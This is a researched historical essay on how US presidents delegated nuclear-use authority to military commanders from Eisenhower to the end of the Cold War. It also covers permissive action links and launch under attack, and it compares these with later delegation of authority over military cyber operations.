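The Joint Chiefs' orders to the Strategic Air Command, published by the State Department as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, describe the authority as an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications. Each commander had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation", and could use the weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity". In each emergency, the authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in the president's place. The delegation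 itself was a standing one, since it did not lapse when communications returned and it outlasted Eisenhower's presidency.

It is harder to tell how a commander far from Washington would have known that a nuclear attack had taken place. Eisenhower insisted on making it "very clear" that a commander "knew in fact" of an attack on the continental United States, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Atlantic commander's instructions required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to use all of them to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The section on retaliation appears to refer to this procedure as the way to authenticate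 an attack. If so, a confirmed loss of communication could substitute for proof of an attack, which is a weaker test than the one Eisenhower described. Censors removed much of the surrounding text, which may have contained further checks.

Censorship also makes it unclear how much of the 1957 draft's proportionality rule survived. At the December 1958 meeting Gordon Gray, the president's national security aide, assured Eisenhower that retaliation would be no more than was needed to eliminate the local threat. The Atlantic commander's instructions list three limitations on his use of the weapons, but the published copy omits them. The instructions did require him to tell his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

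### Conventional attacks on American forces

At the same meeting, Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. Gray told him that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. The instructions therefore allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons first. As Burr explains, if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear weapons.

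This worried Eisenhower. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937. He did not want anyone to turn such an attack on part of an American force into a major war.

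Eisenhower also asked about China. Quarles said that American forces could pursue attackers into any territory except the Soviet Union, and even there if the United States itself had been attacked. Chinese territory therefore had less protection than Soviet territory. Eisenhower thought American forces might hit bases that threatened them, but should not go as far as striking Chungking, a large inland city, "with big weapons". Quarles replied that the document set out only principles and that the president would approve each commander's detailed instructions separately. Eisenhower did not press the point, but he kept the letter for further study instead of approving it.

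His staff had already found problems in the previous draft. Lay pointed out in September 1958 that the draft counted even one submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged as an attack. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern conflict, it might belong to a country in the region. He was also uneasy about letting commanders strike every part of an attacking force, including parts inside Soviet-bloc territory, and warned that with long-range weapons such defense might amount to retaliation. By December the drafters had added the restriction on entering Soviet territory, and Gray told the president that the earlier wording had been too broad.

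The need for speed justifies the rule on conventional attacks less well than it justifies the air defense rule. Bombers might reach their targets within minutes of being identified, but a ground war in Germany would probably have left more time to contact Washington. Burr explains the conventional attack rule by Eisenhower's view of deterrence. American and NATO plans already called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major European war, and Eisenhower could accept a dangerous instruction because he thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to launch an attack that would lead to their own country's destruction.

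### Dulles, the allies and the letter to Gates

Allied governments had reason to care about these rules, since American commanders might fire nuclear weapons from or over their territory. On June 27, 1958, Eisenhower discussed an early draft with senior officials from the State and Defense departments. Dulles mentioned the political advantage of keeping the decision with the president, but did not press the point. He worried more that the instructions would leak, and that allied governments might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

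Eisenhower thought the remedy was secrecy. Only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower was also uneasy about the delegation itself. He said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a quick response might require "greater delegation". He recalled the military theorist Clausewitz's point that war is a political act, and said that civil authorities would naturally seek control. Feaver and Geers see his personal involvement as a response to the political difficulty of delegating nuclear decisions that could endanger close allies.

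The meeting produced a compromise. Commanders defending American forces on foreign soil could not use nuclear weapons in violation of an agreement with the host country. But the State Department would review those agreements and, where it thought appropriate, seek changes to any that made it harder for American forces to defend themselves.

The revised draft also weakened one safeguard for allies. The 1957 authorization had made certain uses "subject to the consent" of the country concerned. Lay noticed that the new wording referred only to applicable agreements or understandings, "if any". Whether the United States needed consent would now depend on what it had previously promised, and those promises could be loose. Knight-Boyle notes that under the agreement Washington made with Britain that same month, consultation depended on the "circumstances at the time".

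Eisenhower was still trying to narrow the instructions on November 2, 1959, when he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense. He had drafted parts of the text himself and wanted nobody to read it as "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve the wording of any further guidance on how commanders should obtain the government's consent. He also told Gates to brief the commanders so that they would all be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions.

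### Admiral Felt's reported delegation in the Pacific

Limiting the instructions to a few senior officers would have achieved little if those officers had passed their authority down. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said this happened in the Pacific. He had done research for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of the Pacific Command. In a 2017 Truthout interview, *Daniel Ellsberg Reveals He Was a Nuclear War Planner*, he said Felt had delegated authority, for use if communications were lost, to the Seventh Fleet and various commanders, who had delegated it further. He said communications in the Pacific failed for part of every day at the time.

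Ellsberg had given a more specific account forty years earlier, at a news conference in San Francisco. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes his account of a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. According to Ellsberg, the major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg also said he had seen an authorization for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting. He went further in the introduction to his 2017 book, reposted as *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, writing that Eisenhower had authorized the regional commanders to delegate to their subordinates.

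The documents support part of this. The 1957 authorization allowed the delegation to extend, where necessary, to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The Seventh Fleet is a numbered fleet, so its commander could have held the authority. A major at an airfield was far below the limit. Eisenhower had also become stricter by December 1958. According to the National Security Archive, a fuller version of that month's minutes shows that he did not want lower-level commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive the authority without his specific approval. The 1957 text had allowed delegation to officers at that level.

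Beyond that, the case for Felt's delegation rests largely on Ellsberg's word. The National Security Archive's 1998 document collection includes the Joint Chiefs' instructions for three commands, but none for the Pacific. Neither that collection nor the Archive's 2001 release contains the handwritten letter that Ellsberg described. The nuclear historian Robert Norris, in a review of Ellsberg's book published by the Arms Control Association, accepts that predelegation was widespread. His opinion carries some weight, but it is not independent evidence of what Felt did.

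The major's story would be alarming even if nobody had given him any authority. He had bombs and aircraft and, by Ellsberg's account, sincerely believed he was allowed to send them. If the radio had failed, he could have acted on that belief even if the rules prohibited it.

### Why civilians gave up control

The political scientist Peter Roman called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in a 1998 article. He asked why "civilian leaders willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted the greater danger this brought. Burr, who quotes the question, thinks historians still find it challenging.

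The president's control over nuclear weapons was weaker than it looked, which partly explains the advance authorization. Knight-Boyle points out that the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's orders to the nuclear forces. A president who died in the opening attack, or who could not get a message through, would have had no control to give up. Advance instructions let him make some decisions beforehand about a war he might never be able to direct.

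Feaver and Geers add that predelegation leaves the legal authority with the president, who can draw the conditions narrowly. Eisenhower's text largely supports this. He set different rules for different attacks, ruled out strikes on Soviet territory in most cases, and ended the commander's power to act alone as soon as communications returned. Such arrangements were also not new. Naval captains once sailed with orders about what to do when they were out of reach, and nobody thought their governments had given up control of the fleet.

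Their argument is strongest for defensive weapons. An antiaircraft missile is useful for only a few minutes, and one fired without proper authority would probably explode over the United States or Canada. A bomb dropped on enemy territory would put far more pressure on the other side to escalate. Eisenhower authorized defensive use first, in 1956. The 1957 authorization added retaliation and the defense of forces abroad, where the argument is weaker. It is weakest for a conventional attack overseas, because the president might have been alive and reachable, and the commander would have been acting only on his own judgment that there was no time to wait.

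Critics' main objection to predelegation is that a commander equipped to act when cut off can also make an unauthorized order look valid. Eisenhower's safeguards depended on people, since a lock on the weapons would have defeated the purpose of the delegation. He chose who read the instructions, made those readers certify that they would keep them secret, and had Gates explain what the president meant. Burr finds that Eisenhower had great confidence in his senior commanders.

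At least one general gave reason to doubt that commanders would stay within their authority. Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers write that he later believed he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The declassified rules let commanders strike first at submarines about to launch missiles at the United States, but nothing in them permits an attack on Soviet air bases before the Soviet Union has attacked. LeMay may have been boasting, but he was saying he would start a war based on his own reading of the intelligence.

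Officers and civilians can also disagree in good faith about what an emergency requires. An officer about to lose his ships or aircraft may feel he must use his weapons before the enemy destroys them, while a president might accept the loss to avoid a nuclear war. Feaver and Geers warn that if political leaders do not keep up with military doctrine, their understanding of it gradually diverges from that of the officers who would carry it out. Eisenhower tried to prevent this with his letter to Gates, but one round of briefings could not bind later commanders.

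Secrecy made it harder both to deter an attack and to correct the rules. If Soviet leaders did not know that American commanders could retaliate without the president, the arrangement could not discourage them from trying to kill him. But publishing the details would have helped them find a way around it and caused the trouble with allies that Dulles feared. Secrecy also meant that few people outside the government knew the rules existed and could question them. Burr dates public knowledge of the instructions to the early 1980s, although Ellsberg had described such a delegation at his news conference in 1977.

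### Delegation within one chain of command

Eisenhower's instructions moved the power to order nuclear use down a single chain, from the president to the secretary of defense and senior commanders. They did not merge two institutions, and no independent body in the American government had a vote on launching that they could take away. The Atomic Energy Commission had held the weapons, but it had never shared the president's right to order their use. The case is therefore good evidence that fear of having little warning of an attack can lead a superior to authorize his own subordinates in advance, but only indirect evidence about what happens when two separate bodies must agree.

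The State Department came closest to being a second approver inside the government. The instructions needed its agreement to take effect, and its objections changed them. But its role ended with the drafting, and a commander under attack did not have to consult it. Host countries had a stronger claim where an agreement gave them one, though Lay's comparison of the drafts suggests their position became less secure.

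The instructions also depended on the separate transfer of custody, because a commander cut off from Washington could use only the weapons he already had.

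## How later presidents kept, revised and partly withdrew the authorization

Eisenhower gave his commanders advance authority when the United States had little early warning of an attack and no dependable way to send a president's orders. Both problems eased over the next two decades, but his instructions had no expiry date, and the available evidence suggests some form of them survived until around the end of the Cold War.

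### Kennedy and Johnson

On January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower had his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, brief Kennedy on emergency arrangements. Goodpaster's record of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), begins with a trial run in which Eisenhower telephoned for helicopters, which arrived in five minutes. Goodpaster then showed Kennedy a satchel of emergency papers and a separate book containing the policy, instructions and controls for the advance authorizations. He explained their "great value" in ensuring that no enemy could catch the country by surprise. The record does not mention any discussion of their dangers.

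Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about the dangers within two weeks of his taking office. In a memorandum on inherited policies that needed review, which Knight-Boyle dates to January 30, 1961, Bundy wrote that an officer cut off from the president during a large Russian operation could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the instructions in force, so they applied during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and 1962 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a commander was most likely to have had reason to use them.

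Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had turned against predelegation by January 1963. He told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He wanted only the president to decide how to answer an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban crisis may have changed his mind, since the Air Force had blundered by test-firing a long-range missile during the crisis. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, approve an updated version of the same instructions.

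The update was code-named Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) describes the briefing that the Joint Chiefs gave Johnson on March 4. According to notes by Johnson's military aide, if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would take charge, and if there was no vice president, McNamara would. The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy. The Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but the notes do not mention him. Burr thinks Johnson and his advisers assumed that control of the weapons would pass from the president to the secretary of defense.

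Johnson approved the new text on March 26. He understood it to be "basically the same" as the instructions that Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. Three presidents had now accepted the arrangement, although Kennedy and Johnson had inherited it and each had senior advisers who saw serious risks in it.

Johnson also kept the authorization secret from voters during the 1964 election campaign. Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, had made statements about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. On September 22 Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive.

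### The Furtherance meeting of October 14, 1968

In September 1968 Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, recommended changing the instructions. Johnson discussed the recommendation on October 14, during a day of meetings mostly about the Vietnam War. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) cover the discussion in less than a page. Clifford reminded Johnson that the instructions applied if the president had been killed in an attack or could not be found. The existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked.

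The orders made no exception for an attack that was small or accidental, or for one in which only one of the two countries had taken part. The plan also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Clifford proposed three changes:

- Commanders could respond against either country instead of both, and the response could be limited.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
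- They would receive two documents instead of one. The second summarized American agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons, including any duty to consult them.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the revision essential and said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. The commanders received briefings on November 4, and the new instructions took effect later, on a date that censors have removed.

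It is unclear how long the orders had included China. Knight-Boyle dates the full response against both countries to 1957. But the authorization Eisenhower approved that year allowed retaliation against the country responsible for an attack, which is hard to reconcile with an order to strike both. The requirement may have come from the first unified nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, which called for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc and China. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that attacking China would be "unfair" if it had done nothing to invite an attack. A revised war plan soon let the president hold back strikes on a chosen country. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions contained no such provision for China. If he is right, a commander acting in the president's place had no instruction to spare China for more than four years,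 even though the president could have done so.

Eisenhower had deliberately allowed his commanders to answer a major conventional attack on American forces with nuclear weapons. By 1968 this policy was outdated, because the Soviet Union could inflict enormous damage in return and NATO had moved away from an automatic nuclear response in 1967. The rule on China, by contrast, seems to have been a defect that officials were slow to fix.

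Secrecy probably delayed both corrections. Even people writing top-secret government studies on the vulnerability of military communications could not freely discuss the instructions. The few officials who knew about them did discuss them among themselves, and an archival list shows that the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department exchanged papers about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. But Burr finds it puzzling that the change did not come under McNamara, who had argued for more flexible nuclear plans throughout his years in office.

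The revision made the delegation safer but did not end it. The Pentagon reminded commanders that they still had the air defense authority granted in 1956. The new orders also specified how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. Johnson's staff apparently left the papers for Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the available record does not show whether he and President Nixon changed anything.

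### Coded locks

While the instructions stayed in force, Kennedy began to limit what people further down the chain of command could do with the weapons. On June 6, 1962, he ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The date on the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) puts the order four months before the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis cannot have prompted it. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a history of how presidents have handled their launch authority, incorrectly places the order eight months after the crisis.

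Attached to the order was a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listing four possible purposes for a lock:

- Stopping a single deranged person from using a weapon.
- Meeting the legal and political requirements for American control of weapons held with allied forces.
- Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat.
- Making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

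Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Protecting a captured weapon would take further work on devices that would destroy it if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal and political questions aside.

Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. On bombs that were hard to refit, technicians would put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and crews would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner estimated the work would be finished by August 1964.

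These locks conflict with predelegation when communications fail. Wiesner pointed out that the weapons would not work unless a higher headquarters sent the number. A headquarters that can send an order to fire can also send the number, but predelegation is meant for when headquarters can send nothing. A commander who is cut off can then fire only if he already has the number, in which case the lock no longer restrains him.

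Wiesner answered that officials could choose who held the number and change their minds later. In an emergency they could release it to the American custodian with each unit and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". They could also give it to a regional commander but not to the squadrons below him. This would have let locks and predelegation work together, and it would have physically enforced Eisenhower's wish to keep the authority among a few senior officers. The major in South Korea whom Ellsberg described believed he could send his aircraft on his own decision, but he could not have armed bombs locked in this way. However, Kennedy's 1962 order covered only NATO weapons, so it would not have applied to the major's bombs.

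The Kennedy administration added two safeguards that worked even when communications failed. A screening program vetted the people who worked with nuclear weapons, and a two-person rule required at least two of them to be present whenever anyone had access to a weapon. Later presidents improved the locks and fitted them to more types of weapon.

### Evidence that the authority ended

Accounts differ on how predelegation ended. Kos and Gibbons write that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used it in some form and that President Clinton reportedly rolled it back. Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992, the year before Clinton took office. It allowed the head of the joint American and Canadian air defense command to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the two countries. By then, he could use them only in specific kinds of attack, under severe restrictions,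 and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whose research showed predelegation continuing into the late 1980s, believed that Eisenhower's precedent had continued "probably to the present time". He said this in March 1998, in remarks that the Acronym Institute (1998) reproduced, but acknowledged that his evidence ended with the Reagan administration. Different authorities may have ended at different times, which could explain why some of these accounts disagree. The government has not disclosed enough to settle the question, and Burr wrote in 2012 that whether predelegation survived in any form was still not public.

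The reasons for withdrawal are somewhat clearer. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". She adds that better warning and communications helped make it possible to return the authority to the president. Burr points to the elaborate plans that officials began developing under Presidents Carter and Reagan to keep the government running after an attack. These plans also dealt with a dead or missing president by helping his legal successors survive.

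The timing suggests that the authority ended more because the Soviet Union collapsed than because of any particular improvement in communications, although no published decision confirms this. Radars that could give fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack entered service in the early 1960s, and warning satellites followed in the early 1970s. If better technology had been enough, the authority might have ended much sooner. But missiles also left a president much less time to act than bombers had, so the original reason for predelegation had not simply weakened. The air defense permission is a better example of an authority that lasted longer than the reason for it. Eisenhower granted it when bombers were the main danger, and it apparently remained in force until after the Soviet collapse.

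### Faster orders from the president

Predelegation deals with short warning by letting someone else decide, but presidents also looked for ways to make the decision faster themselves. In January 1962 Kennedy's naval aide, Tazewell Shepard, drew up questions for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They covered whether the president could order a nuclear strike in an emergency without first consulting the chiefs or the secretary of defense, what he should say when he called the Pentagon's war room, and how the person who answered could be sure who was calling. Burr (2025) writes that Kennedy wanted to be able to launch a strike "without prior staffing at the Pentagon".

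Kennedy was concerned about control as well as speed. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a collection on the president's emergency satchel, explains that he did not want only to say yes or no when the chiefs asked for permission to strike. After he met the chairman, Bundy told McNamara that the president expected to be able to start an emergency conference himself, and that Shepard would hold random drills for this. In 1963 the chiefs produced a handbook of attack options for the satchel. Later presidents also carried a card with codes that proved their identity.

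Predelegation could leave the president out of a decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who can reach the forces within minutes has less need to authorize commanders in advance, but faster procedures also give his advisers less time to object and could exclude almost everyone except him.

Presidents had the least time to decide under a plan called launch under attack, which meant firing American missiles after sensors detected an enemy launch but before the first warhead landed. Supporters hoped it would deter the Soviet Union from trying to destroy the missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the idea through declassified documents. In 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command thought that firing on warning was the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, but considered it "politically unacceptable". The Archive thinks this was probably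 because it would reduce the president's control.

Ten years later a Pentagon study acknowledged that the option might strengthen deterrence but criticized it for requiring the president and his potential successors to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. A president could decide in a few minutes, the study concluded, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The study added that the option would need a way to transfer authority quickly if communications with the president failed. The option therefore brought back the problem that predelegation was supposed to solve and left even less time to solve it.

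Officials put launch under attack into the war plan on October 1, 1979. That fall Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, urged Brzezinski to have it removed. Odom thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He also criticized the targets, which were Soviet silos that would already be empty and some conventional military sites. He feared that hitting them could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger strike, explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the incoming American warheads.

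Odom's memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. A few weeks later, on November 9, the North American air defense command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. The incident supported Odom's worry about false alarms, but it also showed that satellites and other sensors could expose a mistake in time. A less reassuring Pentagon report from 1981 rated the prospects for launch under attack as poor, both in a surprise attack and with American forces already on high alert. In the high-alert case, strikes on the American command system might begin only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the orders that quickly.

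Launch under attack, a temporary measure that let the president act faster, lasted much as the advance permission for his commanders had. In the late 1970s, defense officials described it as "an interim measure" to strengthen deterrence until they could make the missiles less vulnerable. During the 1980s, planners expanded it to include bombers and submarines. George W. Bush, as a candidate, warned about keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for relying less on launch under attack, but neither ended it as president.

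### Sole authority

The president's right to order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement is older than these procedures, but the usual justification for it has changed. Knight-Boyle traces sole authority to Truman's wish to keep overzealous generals from using the bomb unnecessarily. The main argument today is that the president must be able to order a strike quickly. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was "no reason" in logic for the president to have this decision, but that history had given it to him.

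The argument from speed applies mainly when the United States is under attack or about to be. Feaver distinguishes cases in which "the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. Missiles may be minutes away in the first case, but in the second the president is considering a nuclear strike that nobody has forced on him and would usually have time to consult others. The president has the same sole authority in both cases.

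Kos and Gibbons find that no president has seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons first against another nuclear-armed state. They still see a case for involving more people in any such decision, perhaps a few members of Congress, when no attack is imminent. A bill reintroduced in the House in 2025 would go further and require a declaration of war before any first use. Under either approach, the president could still respond alone to an incoming attack, and a second body would have a role only when there was time to involve it.

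Besides speed, an argument for sole authority is that it stops military officers from starting a nuclear war on their own. When Russian President Boris Yeltsin suggested in 1994 that both countries get rid of their nuclear briefcases, Clinton resisted. He valued the American one as a sign that only an elected civilian could decide to use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to require the president's consent, but not a reason to make his consent sufficient.

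In practice the president would probably hear from others before a launch. Kos and Gibbons expect an emergency conference to come first, since military advisers have to authenticate the order. Officers must also refuse an illegal order. But the president can ignore the advice, and a reckless order can still be legal. In 1974, as Nixon's resignation approached, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told military officials to inform him or Kissinger before carrying out any emergency order from the president. He had no legal authority to enforce this, and it is unclear what the officers would have done had one come.

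## Standing authority for military cyber operations

Feaver and Geers studied nuclear predelegation partly to see whether commanders should have similar advance authority over cyber operations. In these operations, a government breaks into computers to spy on, disrupt or damage them. When their chapter came out in 2017, many agencies still took part in these decisions under White House policy. A year later, President Trump let the secretary of defense make many of the decisions. A single cyber operation usually risks far less than a nuclear strike, but the military may want to carry out a great many.

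### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Feaver and Geers thought that speed, surprise and specialization favored predelegation for cyber attacks, as they had in the nuclear case. Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence. Even an officer with advance authority might be too slow, so some defenses would have to work automatically. Attackers also exploit flaws that nobody else has discovered. Leaders can hardly write precise conditions for attacks they cannot foresee, so cyber instructions might have to be looser than nuclear ones. Few political leaders know enough about hacking to choose between technical options in a crisis.

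Two differences between cyber and nuclear attacks made Feaver and Geers cautious about predelegation. A ballistic missile has "a return address", but investigators tracing a hacker often get no further than a hijacked computer in another country, so an officer who hits back quickly may hit the wrong target. Cyber attacks also do much less damage than nuclear war, and victims can sometimes reverse it. Feaver and Geers concluded that cyber attacks did not pose the always/never dilemma, at least not yet. Because predelegation had fewer benefits for cyber operations, they expected cyber commanders to find it harder than nuclear commanders had to persuade political leaders to grant it.

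They found the case for defensive action stronger. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and system administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks. Striking a foreign computer is riskier, because that computer may also support a hospital. A serious counterattack also takes so much planning that advance permission may be unnecessary. One limit they suggested would allow a commander pursuing an attacker to damage foreign systems only if nothing else would stop a grievous attack on the United States.

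They predicted that any predelegation would probably cover only defense. But they warned that nuclear predelegation had spread beyond defense, and that cyber predelegation was even more likely to do so because cyber weapons were less destructive.

### Review by many agencies, 2012

President Obama set out his rules for cyber operations in Presidential Policy Directive 20, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 order that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The directive required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious property damage, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. The head of the department proposing an operation judged whether it was likely to have such consequences.

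Smaller operations also went through review. The department had to coordinate its plans, as appropriate, with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Policy officials had to consider whether an operation might deprive the United States of a source of intelligence, provoke retaliation or set an unwelcome example for other countries. The United States also had to obtain consent from countries where it expected an operation to have effects, with exceptions for self-defense, for military action the president had approved and for other cases he specifically exempted.

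The directive did not give any of these agencies an explicit veto, and unresolved policy disputes went up to committees of senior officials. But Lin (2022), in *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites an account in which the process required consensus among the agencies. If so, one department's objection could at least delay an operation until someone more senior resolved it.

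The same directive contained a standing predelegation for emergencies. The secretary of defense could order defensive action against an imminent or ongoing attack when there was no time to ask the president. The main conditions were:

- The action was necessary to prevent imminent loss of life, or significant damage with lasting national impact to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions.
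- Ordinary network defense and law enforcement would not be enough, or would come too late.
- The action was nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences.
- The secretary coordinated with other agencies if practicable, and reported to the president as soon as feasible.

This is close to the narrow defensive authority that Feaver and Geers favored five years later. It addressed the problem of short warning times and left the review of offensive operations in place.

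The directive also instructed officials to make their policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with similar methods and risks. This partly addressed the need for frequent decisions, because agencies could in principle argue once about a type of operation and then let similar ones through more easily. There is no public record of how often they did so.

### The delegation of 2018

In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is still secret. The Center for Public Integrity (2018), an investigative news organization, reported that, according to officials, the memorandum was meant to let the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence approve retaliatory strikes without the agreement of others in government and, in certain cases, without White House approval.

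The Defense Department's top lawyer gave a narrower description in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (Ney, 2020), saying the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary for "time-sensitive" operations. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon’s General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, adds that officials had earlier disclosed that the delegation was limited to actions that fell short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Chesney cautions that nobody outside the government knows how strictly it defines "time-sensitive", or whether that condition applies to the whole delegation.

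The other agencies lost their power to delay an operation. Lin summarizes remarks by a member of the Joint Staff, who said that whoever received the authority could make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise belong to the National Security Council. According to a *Washington Post* story that Lin also cites, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing.

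Sean Plankey, who had worked on cyber policy in Trump's White House, disputed that the Pentagon could act unilaterally. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* quotes him as saying that the memorandum included "checks and balances". It could include them even if the *Post* was right about overrides, since an agency can have a right to comment on an operation without being able to stop it.

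The agencies fought hard over the memorandum. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, wrote that the existing process was "frozen solid" because the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and others wanted to keep a "stranglehold" on the Pentagon. He also blamed the Pentagon, which he said wanted no oversight, even from the White House, and took an "all or nothing" approach to the negotiations.

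TechTarget's *Constant offensive cyberattacks approved by Pentagon* relays a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon had approved daily offensive operations "short of war" in the spring of 2018, without a formal debate in the White House. If that is right, the August memorandum partly formalized a decision the military had already made.

### What Congress added

Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that same August. The act removed a legal doubt that could have slowed operations, but it did not take a veto away from any agency. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* contains its main provisions. Congress affirmed that the military could operate in cyberspace outside areas of hostilities. It also classed clandestine cyber operations as "traditional military activity", so they did not count as covert action, which requires a written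 finding by the president. In return, the secretary had to include them in quarterly briefings to the congressional defense committees.

The act also let the president authorize Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to respond in proportion to ongoing, systematic attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. In December 2022 Congress passed a similar provision covering any foreign power waging such attacks against the US government or critical infrastructure. Under both laws, the decision to authorize a response starts above the Defense Department.

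Congress strengthened the reporting rules in December 2019. The secretary now has 15 days to tell the armed services committees about any new delegation from the president. He has the same deadline after approving a "concept of operations" under delegated authority, and his notice must include the planned activities, the objectives and the countries involved. This wording suggests that he can approve one plan for a series of operations instead of judging each one separately. Congress can learn of a plan only after he has approved it. By March 1 each year he must also give Congress a summary of every named operation from the previous year that was meant to disrupt or damage systems.

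Congress apparently wrote these rules without reading the memorandum. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said lawmakers had waited more than 17 months to see it, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. After reading it, he said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His statement is some of the better evidence for the defenders, since he belonged to the opposing party and knew the text.

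### Changes under Biden and in Trump's second term

The Biden administration began reviewing the memorandum in early 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. The main dispute was over notifying third countries. If Russian hackers are using a server in a country uninvolved in the conflict, Cyber Command may want to disable the server without telling that country's government. The State Department wanted more say in when to give notice.

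By May the departments had reached an agreement, though Biden had not yet signed it when CyberScoop reported it. Lin, again relying on the *Post*, writes that the Pentagon would have to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The State Department thus gained information and a chance to appeal to the White House, but no reported term gave it a veto. The Biden administration also kept the military's policy of "defending forward", which the Congressional Research Service describes as disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict.

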